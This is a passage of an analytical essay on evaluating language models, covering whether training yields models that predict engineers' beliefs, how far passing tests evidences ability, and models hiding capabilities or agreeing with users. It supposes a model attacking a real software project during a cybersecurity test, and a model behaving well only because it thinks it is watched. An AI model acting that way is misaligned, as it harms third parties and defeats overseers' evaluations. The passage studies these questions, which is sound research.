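The main theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not that it probably will. Real training methods favor some successful models over others because some ways of succeeding are easier to learn. Checking code might be easier to learn than predicting one engineer's blind spots, but a model that has read an enormous amount of human writing may already be good at predicting what people will believe. The theorem does not establish which tendency is stronger.

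It also covers only training that depends on what the model does. Developers could try to reward a model for agreeing with a probe of its own activations, but they would need to know that the probe was detecting what the model believed and not what the model expected the engineer to believe.

### When success is evidence of an ability

A model's answers may still be some evidence of what it knows. Some critics come close to denying this because people are quick to see minds in machines, as users of the early chatbot ELIZA did. In *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, Rushing (2024) examines a rule he finds in their arguments, that passing a test is no evidence of a general mental ability unless there is some theoretical reason to think the system could have it. Such a reason might be that the system's words are connected to things in the world through experience.

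Rushing argues that the rule absurdly makes *failing* the test evidence that the system has the theoretical feature. Suppose, for example, that a model has a 50% chance of having the feature, and that no model can have the ability without it. If the model has the feature, there is a 40% chance that it has the ability, or 80% once it has passed the test. Before the test, the overall chance that it has the ability is 40% of 50%, or 20%.

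If passing is no evidence to someone who doesn't know whether the model has the feature, the chance must still be 20% afterwards. Since 80% of 25% is 20%, passing must have lowered the chance that the model has the feature from 50% to 25%. Failing must therefore raise it. But critics who believe in the feature think it helps produce successful behaviour, so they should expect passing to raise the chance that the model has it and failing to lower it.

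Rushing thinks a weaker rule, which treats passing a test as only slight evidence, either has the same problem or implies that sophisticated behaviour is very common. A critic could accept the second option for language models, since fluent text is now common and a model may reproduce an answer that appeared many times in its training data. Passing a test is strong evidence of an ability only if systems without that ability would probably fail.

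Rushing sets aside models that hide what they can do. With such models, success is usually better evidence than failure. If a model correctly answers hundreds of obscure questions, it must have got the information from somewhere, whatever its goal. Wrong answers could have any of the four explanations. But even a right answer is poor evidence if the user suggested it, since a model that tends to agree with users would have accepted a wrong one too.

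### Models that act as well as talk

Smith and colleagues suggest studying models that can act as well as talk, because their actions may contradict what they say. But the same action can have several explanations, as it would if a model attacked a real software project during a cybersecurity test with internet access.

The model may have believed that the project was only part of the test. To check this, the researchers could replay the scenario many times and tell the model that the project belongs to a real person who has nothing to do with the test. They could also ask it separately whether such an attack would be harmful. Suppose it attacks as often as before but says, when asked separately, that the attack would be harmful.

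If the model believed what the researchers told it, a mistake about the target did not cause the attacks. But MASK's experiments with roles give reason to doubt that telling a model something always changes what it believes. The model might have treated the warning as another detail of an invented scenario. Its separate answers would show that it could recognise the attack as harmful, but not that it took this into account when it attacked.

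Better conduct would be ambiguous too. If another model attacked less often in the same replay but said more often that it was being tested, it might be less willing to harm the project's owner, or it might be behaving well because it thought it was being watched.
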